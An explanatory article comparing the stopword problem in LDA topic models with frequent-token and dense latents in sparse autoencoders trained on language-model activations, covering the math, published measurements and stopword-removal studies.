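# What the stopword problem in topic models teaches about sparse autoencoders

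## Topic models, sparse autoencoders and common words

A topic model is a statistical model that describes each document in a collection as a mixture of topics, each of which is a probability distribution over words. People fit topic models to collections too large to read in full, such as patents, newspaper archives and forum posts, and read the topics instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can describe.

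Topic models and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both learn from running text, which is full of words like "the", "of" and "and". These are stopwords, words so common across a corpus (the whole collection of texts) that they carry little information about any one document's subject. A domain-specific stopword is a content word that carries little information in one particular corpus because nearly every document there uses it, such as "child" in a forum for parents. Users of topic models have struggled with both kinds for more than twenty years. Researchers began training SAEs on language models around 2023 and have also had trouble with very common words, which take up part of the SAE's capacity and clutter the descriptions of what it has learned.

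### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) describes it as a procedure for generating documents. Real documents aren't written this way, but the procedure is useful because a computer can work backwards from a set of documents to the topics that would plausibly have produced them.

The recipe needs a fixed number of topics, $K$, and a vocabulary of $V$ words. Topic $k$ is a list of $V$ probabilities, $\beta_k$, which add up to one. Then, for each document:

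1. Draw a topic mixture $\theta$, a list of $K$ shares that add up to one, from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$.
2. For each word position, draw one topic at random according to the shares in $\theta$.
3. Draw the word for that position from the chosen topic's distribution.

(The original version also draws the document's length at random, which makes no difference to anything that follows.) Word order plays no part, an assumption with the name "bag of words". The probability of finding word $w$ at any position is therefore a weighted average over topics:

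$$p(w \mid \theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k \, \beta_{k,w}$$

In *Probabilistic Topic Models*, Steyvers and Griffiths fitted 300 topics to about 37,000 passages from educational texts. One topic gives "drugs" a probability of 0.069, "drug" 0.060 and "medicine" 0.027. Another gives "red" 0.202 and "blue" 0.099. A passage about how a drug altered someone's perception of colour would draw on both. A word can have a high probability in more than one topic, which is useful for a word like "bank" that fits topics about both money and rivers, but it also means that "the" can have a high probability in all 300.

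The Dirichlet distribution in step 1 is a distribution over lists of shares, so a single draw from it is a whole topic mixture. Its density is proportional to $\prod_k \theta_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$. Steyvers and Griffiths interpret each $\alpha_k$ as a prior count of the words in a document that belong to topic $k$, before any of its words are observed. In a symmetric prior all the $\alpha_k$ are equal, so the prior doesn't favour any particular topic. If their common value $\alpha$ is below 1, the density is highest where one topic has nearly the whole share, so the prior favours documents that use only a few topics. Values above 1 favour even mixtures.

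LDA as people now use it has a second Dirichlet prior, on the topics themselves, with a parameter usually written $\eta$. Each topic starts with $\eta$ imaginary occurrences of every word in the vocabulary. Blei and colleagues added this prior to the basic model because a new document almost always contains some word that the training documents lacked, and without the extra counts the model gives that word, and hence the whole document, a probability of zero. Steyvers and Griffiths found that $\alpha = 50/K$ and $\eta = 0.01$ work well on many collections. With 300 topics, $\alpha$ is one sixth, well inside the range that favours few topics per document.

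Both priors turn up again in the fitting. In the method called Gibbs sampling, the computer first assigns every word in the corpus to a topic at random. It then goes back over the words one at a time, many times, and redraws each assignment. For an occurrence of word $w$ in document $d$, the probability of choosing topic $k$ is proportional to

$$\frac{n_{w,k} + \eta}{n_k + V\eta} \times (n_{d,k} + \alpha)$$

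where $n_{w,k}$ counts the other occurrences of $w$ now in topic $k$, $n_k$ counts all the other words in that topic, and $n_{d,k}$ counts the other words of document $d$ that are in it. A word thus tends to go where the same word has gone elsewhere, and also where the rest of its document has gone.

### Why common words fill the topics

Fitting LDA means finding topics, and a mixture of topics for each document, that make the observed corpus probable. Given the topics and mixtures, the probability of the corpus is a product with one factor for each word occurrence, so its log is a sum with one term for each occurrence. An occurrence of "the" therefore counts as much as an occurrence of "nanotube", and "the" occurs far more often.

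Zipf's law describes how much more often common words occur than rare ones. If the words of a text are ranked from most to least common, the frequency of the word at rank $r$ is roughly proportional to $1/r$. Linguists call an entry in the vocabulary a word type and each of its occurrences in a text a word token. In the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, the type "the" accounts for nearly 7% of the tokens and "of" for about half that. If the law held exactly for a vocabulary of 50,000 types, the ten most common would make up about a quarter of all tokens and the hundred most common about 45%.

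Zipf's law does not hold exactly. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three precise versions of it to 31,075 English books and other texts from Project Gutenberg. At the usual 5% significance level, the best version was an acceptable fit for about 40% of the texts, another was acceptable for 15%, and the third fitted very poorly. This hardly matters for stopwords, because a small number of word types account for a very large part of any English text, whether or not their frequencies follow a true power law.

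Now suppose that a document of 1,000 words contains 60 uses of "the", and that someone would like topics without "the" in them. Let every topic give it a probability of 0.001. The document's own probability for "the" is a weighted average of the topics' probabilities, so it is 0.001 as well, whatever the mixture. The true rate is 0.06, sixty times higher. Each use of "the" therefore costs $\ln 60$, or about 4.1 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability on the natural scale), and the 60 uses together cost

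$$60 \times \ln(60) \approx 246 \text{ nats.}$$

A loss of 246 nats makes those 60 words about $10^{107}$ times less probable. The probability no longer assigned to "the" can go to the other 940 words. If it is shared among them in proportion to their existing probabilities, each becomes about 6% more probable, which recovers some 57 nats and leaves a net loss of around 190. By comparison, if the document uses "autism" three times and a good topic for its subject makes that word six times as probable, the model gains $3 \times \ln 6$, a little over 5 nats.

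So "the" must have a high probability in at least one topic. Fan, Doshi-Velez and Miratrix (2017) make the same point in *Assessing Topic Model Relevance*, where they explain that LDA can't fit the data well if frequent words have low probabilities in every topic. One topic could be enough. If it gave "the" a probability of 0.3 and made up a fifth of every document, "the" would average 0.06 even if its probability were zero in all the other topics. With the usual symmetric priors this tends not to happen, and the Gibbs formula shows roughly why. After the random start, "the" is spread about evenly over all the topics, so the first factor is much the same for each of them. The assignment of each "the" then depends mainly on the second factor, which is largest for the topic that already dominates the document. A prior that treats all topics equally and favors few topics per document does little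 to change this. In practice, according to Wallach, Mimno and McCallum in *Rethinking LDA*, extremely common words "tend to dominate all topics".

### What a stopword-filled topic looks like

Wallach and colleagues left the stopwords in a set of 1,016 patent abstracts on carbon nanotechnology, about 103,000 tokens, to see what topics LDA would produce. Wallach's slides for a talk, *Statistical Topic Models for Studying Collaborative Processes* (2011), show some of the results under the ordinary priors. The top five words of one topic are "a, field, emission, an, electron". Another has "the, of, a, to, and". A third has "the, invention, of, to, present", which includes both general stopwords and patent stopwords, since nearly every patent abstract describes a "present invention".

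The first topic is salvageable, because a reader who knows the area will recognise field emission, a way of drawing electrons out of a material. The second is useless. The purpose of the exercise was to follow the rise of particular technologies through the patent record, and a reader could not name this topic, let alone plot it over time. In a short imaginary dialogue in Wallach's slides, a user complains that all the topics consist of "the" and "of", is advised to remove stopwords, and then reports that they now all consist of "invention", "present" and "thereof".

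Fan and colleagues measured how many of the top words in topics were stopwords, using three corpora. They fitted 20 topics to each corpus without removing any words, then checked the 30 most probable words of every topic against a standard list of 127 English stopwords. For 656,972 posts from support forums for people with autism and their carers, 76% of the top words were on the list. The figure was 39% for a government database of workplace accidents and 8% for 403 abstracts from a machine learning conference. Fan and colleagues point to the abstracts' terse, technical style as a reason for the low figure, but the top words of those topics still did not form coherent themes. The high share in the autism forums does not depend on the word list, since ten people using their own judgement marked 71% of the words in topics from those forums as low-information.

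Fan and colleagues identified one of the forum topics as being about difficulties at school, but its ten most probable words were "social, diagnosis, as, an, or, only, are, autism, that, child". None of these words refers to school. Six are grammatical filler, and two of the others, "autism" and "child", fit almost any thread on the site. The words that would identify the subject may well be further down the distribution, but people look at the list of top words, and each stopword in it displaces a word that might have helped. Stopwords also make the topics resemble one another. And since the mixture $\theta$ divides up all the words in a document, including stopwords, a topic's share of a document partly reflects how the sampler happened to assign words like "the".

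The tidy topics that made LDA popular came from text with common words already removed. Blei and colleagues deleted the words on a standard stop list before fitting 100 topics to 16,000 newswire articles. They displayed one topic on the arts, with "film", "show", "music" and "movie" near the top. Even with the stop-list words gone, the top word in that topic was "new", which was also among the top ten words of a topic about government budgets.

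### Tokens and the residual stream

An SAE takes its data from inside a language model. Before the model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of perhaps 50,000 or more strings. A common word such as "the" usually has its own entry, while the tokeniser splits a rare word into several pieces. Punctuation marks and line breaks have entries too. "Token" has a slightly different meaning in linguistics, but the two meanings mostly coincide for common English words.

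The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. At first it contains little more than the token's identity and its position in the text. As the layers add to it, it gains information from earlier tokens, such as what the passage is about or which noun a pronoun refers to. The model uses the final total to predict the next token.

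The individual numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret, and so are the model's neurons, the computing units inside a layer. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The likely explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a combination of many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many features. If so, the meaningful units are directions in the vector space, and they far outnumber its dimensions.

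### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to find those directions. Its input is one activation vector $x$, taken at one token position in one layer, and its output is an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the same vector. In between, the SAE has to describe $x$ by means of a few items from a large dictionary. The basic version, in the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, is

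$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed bias vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the input, multiplies by a matrix, adds a second bias, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $z$ has one number for each unit in the dictionary. These units are called latents, and each number is a latent's activation, which is zero when the latent is inactive on this token. Many papers call the latents "features".

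The right-hand equation is the decoder. Each latent has a decoder direction, a column of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ with as many entries as $x$. The decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's activation, adds up the results, and adds $b_{\text{pre}}$ again. The decoder bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ is the same for every token, so the latents have to supply whatever differs between tokens. If no latent were ever active, the best bias would be the average activation vector.

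Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce the reconstruction error, the squared distance $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, over a very large number of tokens from ordinary text. Reconstruction alone would not give anything interpretable, since a dictionary much larger than the input has endless ways to reproduce it. The SAE also has to be sparse, with only a few latents active on each token, and there are several ways to bring that about:

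- An L1 penalty adds $\lambda \sum_i z_i$ to the loss, so that all activation has a price, with the side effect that the activations which survive come out too small.
- A TopK SAE has no penalty; for each token it keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, passes an activation on unchanged if it is above the threshold and sets it to zero otherwise, usually with a penalty on the number of active latents.

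Gao and colleagues introduced TopK to language-model SAEs, partly because it lets a researcher set the number of active latents instead of searching for a value of $\lambda$ that produces it. They used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4, over 40 billion tokens. When they replaced $x$ with the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and ran the rest of GPT-4 on it, the predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

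Researchers mostly want the latents, and they compute $\hat{x}$ in order to get them. To find out what a latent stands for, they collect passages on which it is strongly active and look for what the passages share, or ask a language model to write the explanation. Shu and colleagues mention a latent in GPT-4 that responds to statements that people have flaws, and one in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for sycophantic praise. With labelled latents, researchers can check which ones are active when a model behaves oddly. They also steer models by adding a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream and watching how the output changes.

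For common words, the most useful number to know about a latent is its activation density, the share of tokens on which it is active. In a TopK SAE, the average density is $k$ divided by the number of latents, so with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$ it is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. Individual latents can be far from this average. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents were dead, but they reduced this to 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE. Dense latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, which is over a hundred times the average in this example. A latent that is active on half of all tokens takes up one of the 32 available places on those tokens, leaving 31 for everything else.

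## How closely the two models correspond

LDA and SAEs both describe an item of data as a combination of a few shared components, which are topics in LDA and decoder directions in an SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) define a topic model that generates vectors instead of words, and they derive the loss of an L1-penalised SAE from it. But the link is looser than the title suggests, especially for SAEs trained on single tokens, which are the ones with the stopword problem. The stopword remedies developed for topic models over twenty years may therefore need more than minor changes to work on SAEs.

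### A topic model for vectors

Girrbach and Akata's continuous topic model generates embeddings. An embedding, in their sense, is one vector that a neural network computes to represent a whole document or image. For each document, the recipe is:

1. Draw a topic mixture $\theta$ from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA.
2. Draw the number of contributions, $N$, from a Poisson distribution with mean $\rho$.
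3. For each contribution, draw a topic according to the shares in $\theta$. Then draw a direction close to that topic's own direction $\mu_k$, and a positive number for the strength, and multiply the two.
4. Add up all the contributions and a little Gaussian noise. The sum is the embedding.

The contributions correspond to words in LDA. LDA averages word distributions, while the expected embedding in this model is a sum of the topic directions, with weights proportional to $\theta_k$ if all topics have the same average strength. LDA has no counterpart to the strengths, which this model needs because embeddings can lie anywhere in the vector space, and shares that add up to one could only produce points between the topic directions.

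The model no longer contains words. A topic is a direction, so it assigns no probability to "the" or any other word. To get word lists, Girrbach and Akata learn a word distribution for each latent in a separate step after training, with a background distribution to absorb the common words.

### From the topic model to the SAE loss

The strengths follow a Gamma distribution with shape $r$ and rate $\tau$. The first assumption is that there are very many contributions and each is very small. Formally, $\rho$ grows without limit and $r$ shrinks towards zero, while their product $\rho r$ approaches a finite number $\kappa$. The sum of $m$ independent Gamma variables with shape $r$ and the same rate is a Gamma variable with shape $mr$. Topic $k$ supplies about $\rho\theta_k$ contributions, so its total strength $S_k$ has a Gamma distribution with shape $\kappa\theta_k$.

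The second assumption removes the scatter within each topic, so that all its contributions point exactly along $\mu_k$. The embedding is then

$$D = \sum_k S_k \, \mu_k + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. This already has the form of an SAE's decoder, with topic directions as the decoder directions and strengths as the activations.

The third assumption is that the strengths of different topics are independent given $\theta$. The overall strength $s = \sum_k S_k$ then has a Gamma distribution with shape $\kappa$, and the shares $S_k/s$ have a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\kappa\theta_k$. When $\kappa$ is large, those shares are very close to $\theta_k$, so Girrbach and Akata replace $S_k$ with $z_k = s\,\theta_k$.

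It remains to find $s$ and $\theta$ for a given embedding. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the pair of values with the highest probability density given the data. By Bayes' rule this density is proportional to the probability of the data times the prior, so finding the estimate means minimising

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|D - Wz\|^2 + \tau s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k ,$$

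where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions. The squared error comes from the Gaussian noise, which has variance $\sigma^2$. The two terms in $s$ come from its Gamma prior, and the last sum comes from the Dirichlet prior on $\theta$. Girrbach and Akata now set $\kappa = 1$ and every $\alpha_k = 1$, and both logarithmic terms vanish. Since the shares add up to one, $s$ is simply the sum of the activations, which leaves

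$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|D - Wz\|^2 + \tau \sum_k z_k .$$

This is the L1 loss up to a constant factor, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\tau$. An SAE's encoder approximates the solution in one step instead of solving a separate optimisation problem for every vector.

TopK SAEs have no penalty, so they need a different argument. If the number of contributions is finite, each topic has some probability of contributing nothing, and an exact MAP estimate would require searching every possible set of active topics. Girrbach and Akata treat TopK as a shortcut that fixes the size of the set in advance and uses the encoder to select its members. They associate TopK with few contributions per embedding, whereas the L1 version needs infinitely many.

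### Weak points in the derivation

The derivation needs $\kappa$ to be large at one step and equal to 1 at another. If $\kappa$ is 50, the shares are close to $\theta$, as the replacement of $S_k$ requires, but the prior on $s$ contributes $\tau s - 49\log s$, which is smallest at $s = 49/\tau$. This pulls the total activation towards that value instead of towards zero, so it isn't an L1 penalty. If $\kappa$ is 1, the prior does give an L1 penalty, but the shares are often far from $\theta$. For a document whose mixture is half one topic and half another, the realised shares lie between 40% and 60% only about 13% of the time, and about 41% of the time one topic gets more than 90% of the strength. The last formula is still a correct MAP estimate for a simplified model in which $s$ and $\theta$ generate the embedding directly. The error is in the step from the original recipe, with its many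 small word-like contributions, to that model.

Setting every $\alpha_k$ to 1 also removes the preference for documents with few topics that LDA users normally build in. An L1 SAE instead gets its sparsity from a penalty on total strength, which LDA does not have.

The same loss also follows from a model without any topics. If each activation has its own independent exponential prior and the noise is Gaussian, the MAP estimate again minimises squared error plus a multiple of $\sum_k z_k$. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) interpret SAE training in essentially this way, following Olshausen and Field's 1990s work on sparse coding, a method of breaking images into a few reusable parts. So we can't tell from the loss whether an SAE is a topic model. That depends on the data and on what the latents come to represent.

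Girrbach and Akata merged latents into broader topics, picked one active topic for each document, and asked a language model whether the topic was relevant to the document. The answer was yes for 38% of the active topics on average, against 29% for the best of eight other topic models. That is a good result by the standards of the field, but it is far from enough to justify reading activations as a document's topic shares. Girrbach and Akata also warn that activation strength does not always match a topic's importance.

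### Tokens in place of documents

For the stopword problem, the most important difference is whether a model is trained on documents or on single tokens. Girrbach and Akata trained their general-purpose text SAE on embeddings of 480 million passages, each between one and ten sentences long. Interpretability researchers usually train SAEs on activation vectors from single token positions. The equations work for both kinds of vector, but common words enter the two kinds of data quite differently.

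| | LDA | Continuous topic model | SAE on token activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item of data | a document's word counts | a document's embedding | the activation vector at one token |
| One component | a distribution over words | a topic direction | a decoder direction |
| Amount of a component | a share; shares add up to one | a share times an overall strength | an activation, usually zero |
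| Measure of fit | probability of the words | squared error | squared error |
| Effect of one more "the" | one more term in the log-probability | a slight change to one embedding | one more vector to reconstruct |

Nearly every English document contains "the" many times, so the word probably adds much the same thing to each document's embedding, and a fixed bias can account for most of it. An SAE trained on token activations gets a new vector at every "the". If the word makes up 6% of the text, a billion training tokens include 60 million such vectors, and the loss counts each of them as much as a vector from any other position. LDA also gives every word occurrence equal weight. In this respect, an SAE trained on tokens is closer to LDA than the continuous topic model is, for a reason unrelated to the derivation.

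Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, tested how much the unit of data matters. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens of text each time. A token SAE reconstructed individual activation vectors, and a chunk SAE reconstructed averages over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They sampled 1,000 latents from each SAE and, for each latent, examined ten passages from different documents on which it was strongly active. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of the passages shared a meaning or function that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain. By this test, 17.2% of the token SAE's sampled latents were high-level, compared with 34.8% of the chunk SAE's. These percentages are of all sampled latents, however rarely active, so part of the gap may reflect how much of each dictionary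 was in use. Even so, averaging over more text seems to make latents more like topics, though about two thirds of the chunk SAE's sampled latents still failed the test.

The low figure for the token SAE suggests another way to match the two models, in which latents correspond to words. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) build topic models this way in *Model Directions, Not Words*. For each document, they count the tokens on which each latent is strongly active, meaning above the 80th percentile of its non-zero activations. They then fit LDA to these counts as if they were word counts, so each topic is a distribution over latents. Before fitting, they use a language model to filter out latents that have no bearing on topics, such as those for low-level grammar, which is stopword removal applied to latents. For SAEs trained on tokens, matching latents to words seems more natural for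 many latents, although some do follow a subject through a passage as a topic would.

### Squared error and dependent latents

LDA has to give "the" a high probability in some topic, but an SAE doesn't need a latent for it. The error from leaving something out of a reconstruction is roughly the squared length of the missing piece, and can't exceed that. Omitting a piece twice as long therefore adds four times the error. Whether a latent for "the" is worthwhile depends on how often it would be active and how much of the vector it would explain. Decoder directions can also cancel each other, because their entries may be negative, while a topic can only add probability. An SAE could therefore represent "the" in one context as a general direction for "the" plus a correction, which LDA can't do.

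The independence assumption is less realistic. It adds no restriction within the continuous topic model, because dividing a Poisson number of contributions at random among topics always gives independent counts. The restriction comes from the Dirichlet prior on $\theta$, which can't express that documents about hospitals are often about insurance too. LDA has the same limitation. Real latents do tend to occur together. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes groups of latents for sports, clinical studies and family whose members were active near one another far more often than chance.

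Such dependence can distort what an SAE learns. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with one latent on artificial vectors built from two orthogonal features. When the features occurred independently, the latent matched the more frequent one. When the second feature could occur only with the first, the latent's direction also included about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the features tended not to occur together, it included a negative amount of the second. Chanin and colleagues traced this to the squared error, which is lower for a mixed direction than for one that matches a single feature if the SAE has too few latents to give each feature its own.

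The artificial SAE learned correlated features correctly when it had enough latents. In SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B, with between 128 and 65,536 latents, the mixing fell a great deal as the number of latents grew but never reached zero. A latent for a subject may therefore contain a little of whatever usually appears with that subject, including common words, much as an LDA topic does. However, Chanin and colleagues did not test common words in particular.

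The loss of a token SAE also assumes that each position is independent of the others. Lubana and colleagues examined activations from two language models and found that the vectors for the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. The number of dimensions needed to describe the vectors also grew with position in the text. An SAE that assumes the same sparsity at every position does not fit such data well. LDA ignores word order too, but it finds subjects by requiring all the words in a document to share one topic mixture. A token SAE's loss does not connect the tokens in a document, so any information about the subject has to come from the language model's activations.

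### Three frequency problems

People who talk about stopwords in SAEs may mean any of three problems, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

Common tokens can take up space in an SAE's dictionary. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) give the example of a latent in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B that responds to "The" at the start of sentences. In *Tokenized SAEs*, which proposes a separate bias for each token, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The closest equivalent in topic modelling is a topic made up entirely of stopwords, like the one from the patent abstracts, which uses up one of a limited number of topics. However, LDA with ordinary priors spreads "the" over many topics and makes them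 less clear, whereas a latent for "The" may be perfectly clear but takes a place that could have gone to something less obvious.

Another complaint is about dense latents, which are active on a large part of all text. They resemble a topic that has a sizeable share in every document and so doesn't help tell documents apart. But dense latents need not have anything to do with common words. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that many of them track things the language model uses, such as the position in a sentence. A latent that is active on every "the" and nowhere else has a density of about 6%, which is too low to count as dense, and latents for other common tokens are mostly much sparser. So removing all the dense latents would leave nearly all the token latents in place.

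Common words can also dominate the description of a useful latent, because the passages researchers use to interpret it are full of ordinary grammar. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, call this "frequency bias" and explain it with their own topic model. In their model, a text has an underlying subject that changes slowly from word to word, and each word also brings a local linguistic pattern. A text of $N$ words therefore has one subject but $N$ instances of linguistic patterns, so a search for typical passages mostly finds the patterns.

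Fan and colleagues' forum topic about difficulties at school had the same defect, with no school-related word in its top ten. In such a case, choosing better words to describe the topic can be enough, without retraining the model. The same change would not improve a dictionary full of token latents, because it would only make their descriptions more accurate.

### What a frequent latent is worth

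The pressure on dictionary space follows from the way the loss averages over tokens. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats SAE training as a question of how to divide $N$ latents among the features in the data. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the error that remains on it once it has $n_i$ latents, the best division minimises

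$$\sum_i p_i \, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

This assumes that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces, which the paper acknowledges is not true in practice. But it makes the role of frequency clear, because every improvement is multiplied by $p_i$.

A rough calculation, which is illustrative and not a published result, shows how much a latent's frequency can matter. Suppose one latent is active on 6% of tokens, about the rate of "the", and another, for some specialised subject, is active on one token in 100,000. If each removes the same amount of squared error, $g$, whenever it is active, the first reduces the average error per token by $0.06g$ and the second by $0.00001g$, a 6,000-fold difference. In a training batch of 4,096 tokens, the frequent latent is active about 246 times, while the rare one is active about once every 24 batches.

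An L1 penalty doesn't change the ratio if the two latents have equal activations, because the penalty applies to each only when it is active. To match the common latent, the rare one would have to remove 6,000 times as much squared error per activation, which means supplying a piece of the vector about 77 times as long. This will seldom be possible, because a latent can't remove more error from a token than was there.

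The factor of 6,000 applies to the first latent for each feature. Once "the" has a latent, a second one has less error left to remove. If each further latent for "the" removed half as much error as the one before, the first thirteen would each remove more than the first latent for the rare subject. If the gains fell more slowly, with the $n$th latent removing $1/n^2$ as much error as the first, the first 77 would. How much of the dictionary a common token takes up therefore depends on how varied its activation vectors are, as well as on its frequency. Dooms and Wilhelm's measurements on GPT-2 small are consistent with this. The reconstruction error for single tokens fell as their frequency rose, and the most common tokens had their own latents, while less common ones shared a latent with tokens of similar meaning.

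## Deleting common words and deleting dense latents

The oldest remedy for stopwords is to delete them. It's so easy that researchers such as Fan and colleagues use it as the baseline for more elaborate methods. The counterpart in an SAE is to drop the dense latents, either by hiding them from people who read the dictionary or by removing what they represent. Deleting stopwords does little harm to a topic model because the other words hardly depend on them, but deleting dense latents is riskier because the language model uses at least some of the directions they represent.

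### How people make stop lists

Stop lists come from search engines. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (Dickinson, 2026) traces them to Hans Peter Luhn, who argued at IBM in the late 1950s that words of middling frequency are the best for telling documents apart. Stop lists were also practical, because dropping the most common words made the document file 30% to 50% smaller. Once search engines had good compression and could give common words a low weight, they moved from lists of two or three hundred words to very short ones, and then to none. People who analyse text for other purposes kept using stop lists.

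Stopword lists vary widely. *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages* (Nothman, Qin and Yurchak, 2018) compares 52 English lists of between 24 and 988 words each. Together the lists contain 2,066 different words, of which only 64 are on more than 80% of the lists and 807 are on just one. Some of the differences are accidents. The list in scikit-learn, a machine learning library, came from a research group in Glasgow and originally included "computer" and the misspelling "fify". It had "very" but not "really", and "has" but not "does". It also lacked "ve", which the library's own tokeniser produces when it splits "we've".

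Another approach is to delete any word that appears in too many documents. According to *Analysing the Impact of Removing Infrequent Words on Topic Quality* (Bystrov, Naboka-Krell and colleagues, 2023), some researchers set the limit at 99% of documents, but there are no firm rules for choosing it. A 99% limit can miss even very common words. The patent abstracts in Wallach's example average about 101 words. If words occurred independently at their Brown Corpus rates, "the" would appear in 99.9% of abstracts of that length and "of" in about 97%, so the rule would delete "the" but keep "of". It would be even less likely to delete "invention".

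Domain-specific stopwords usually need a list made for the corpus. *Visual Exploration of Stopword Probabilities in Topic Models* (Xue, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "coronavirus" in a collection of medical papers from 2020. The usual procedure is to fit a model, read every topic, add the unhelpful words to the list and fit again. This is slow, and people disagree about which words to add.

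Xue and colleagues automated part of this. For each word, they calculated the share of each topic's documents that contain it and sorted these shares from highest to lowest. The shares stay fairly level for a stopword and fall steeply for a word that belongs to a few topics. They trained a classifier on 49 stopwords and 51 topic words, then applied it to 4,920 research publications from one university. It identified 27 further stopwords, including "data", "model", "paper" and "study". The training set had listed "data", "model", "study", "use" and even "this" as topic words, because each was among the top two words of some topic, but the classifier labeled all five as stopwords.

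### Deleting words before or after fitting

Work on stopword lists is worthwhile only if stopwords make the rest of the model worse. If they hide the patterns among content words, people should delete them before fitting. But they might have no effect on the content words, or even help by repeating the same patterns. *Pulling Out the Stops* (Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno, 2017) tests these possibilities.

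Schofield and colleagues used a 1% sample of *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 (10.3 million tokens) and US presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1790 to 2009, split into 19,254 paragraphs (1.3 million tokens). A standard list of 524 stopwords covered 37% of the tokens in the first corpus and 46% in the second. They fitted LDA with 10, 50 and 200 topics, and trained ten models for each of three treatments, which were keeping the stopwords, deleting them before fitting, and deleting them after fitting.

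Deleting afterwards means discarding every stopword's topic assignment and recalculating the topics and the document mixtures from what is left. If $S$ is the set of stopwords, and we ignore the small prior counts, the new probability of a remaining word $w$ in topic $k$ is

$$\beta'_{k,w} = \frac{\beta_{k,w}}{1 - \sum_{s \in S} \beta_{k,s}} .$$

Deleting stopwords from a trained topic scales up the probability of every remaining word by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. The new list of top words is the original list with the stopwords skipped. The document mixtures do change, because a document's topic shares no longer count its uses of "the", whichever topics the sampler had assigned them to.

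The table below shows two of the measures for 50 topics. Coherence here measures how much more often a topic's top words occur together than they would by chance, with a maximum of 1. Accuracy is how often a classifier correctly identified a document's main topic from the 15 most probable words of each topic.

| Corpus | Coherence: kept | Deleted before | Deleted after | Accuracy: kept | Deleted before | Deleted after |
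|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.060 | 0.127 | 0.121 | 47.1% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| The same in 100-word segments | 0.053 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 47.1% | 54.0% | 53.3% |
| The same with fixed priors | 0.055 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 62.6% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| State of the Union | 0.044 | 0.066 | 0.061 | 43.8% | 48.7% | 48.8% |

Deleting common words clearly helps, and doing so before rather than after training matters much less. Deleting afterwards achieved 80% to 96% of the coherence gain from deleting first. Schofield and colleagues fairly conclude that the timing has very little effect, although deleting first scored slightly higher in all four rows, and again in all four with 200 topics. With 10 topics, deleting afterwards scored higher in three of the four cases. Deleting first gave significantly better accuracy only for the 100-word segments, and significantly worse accuracy for the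 ordinary *New York Times* models.

They also checked how well the models predicted unseen articles. With 50 topics, the average log-probability per token was −10.708 when they deleted stopwords first and −10.702 when they deleted them afterwards, a difference smaller than the standard error. Deleting first gave slightly higher mutual information between topics and documents, which measures how much a token's topic reveals about which document it came from. Among content words alone, deleting the most common stopwords made some difference, and each later extension of the list made less.

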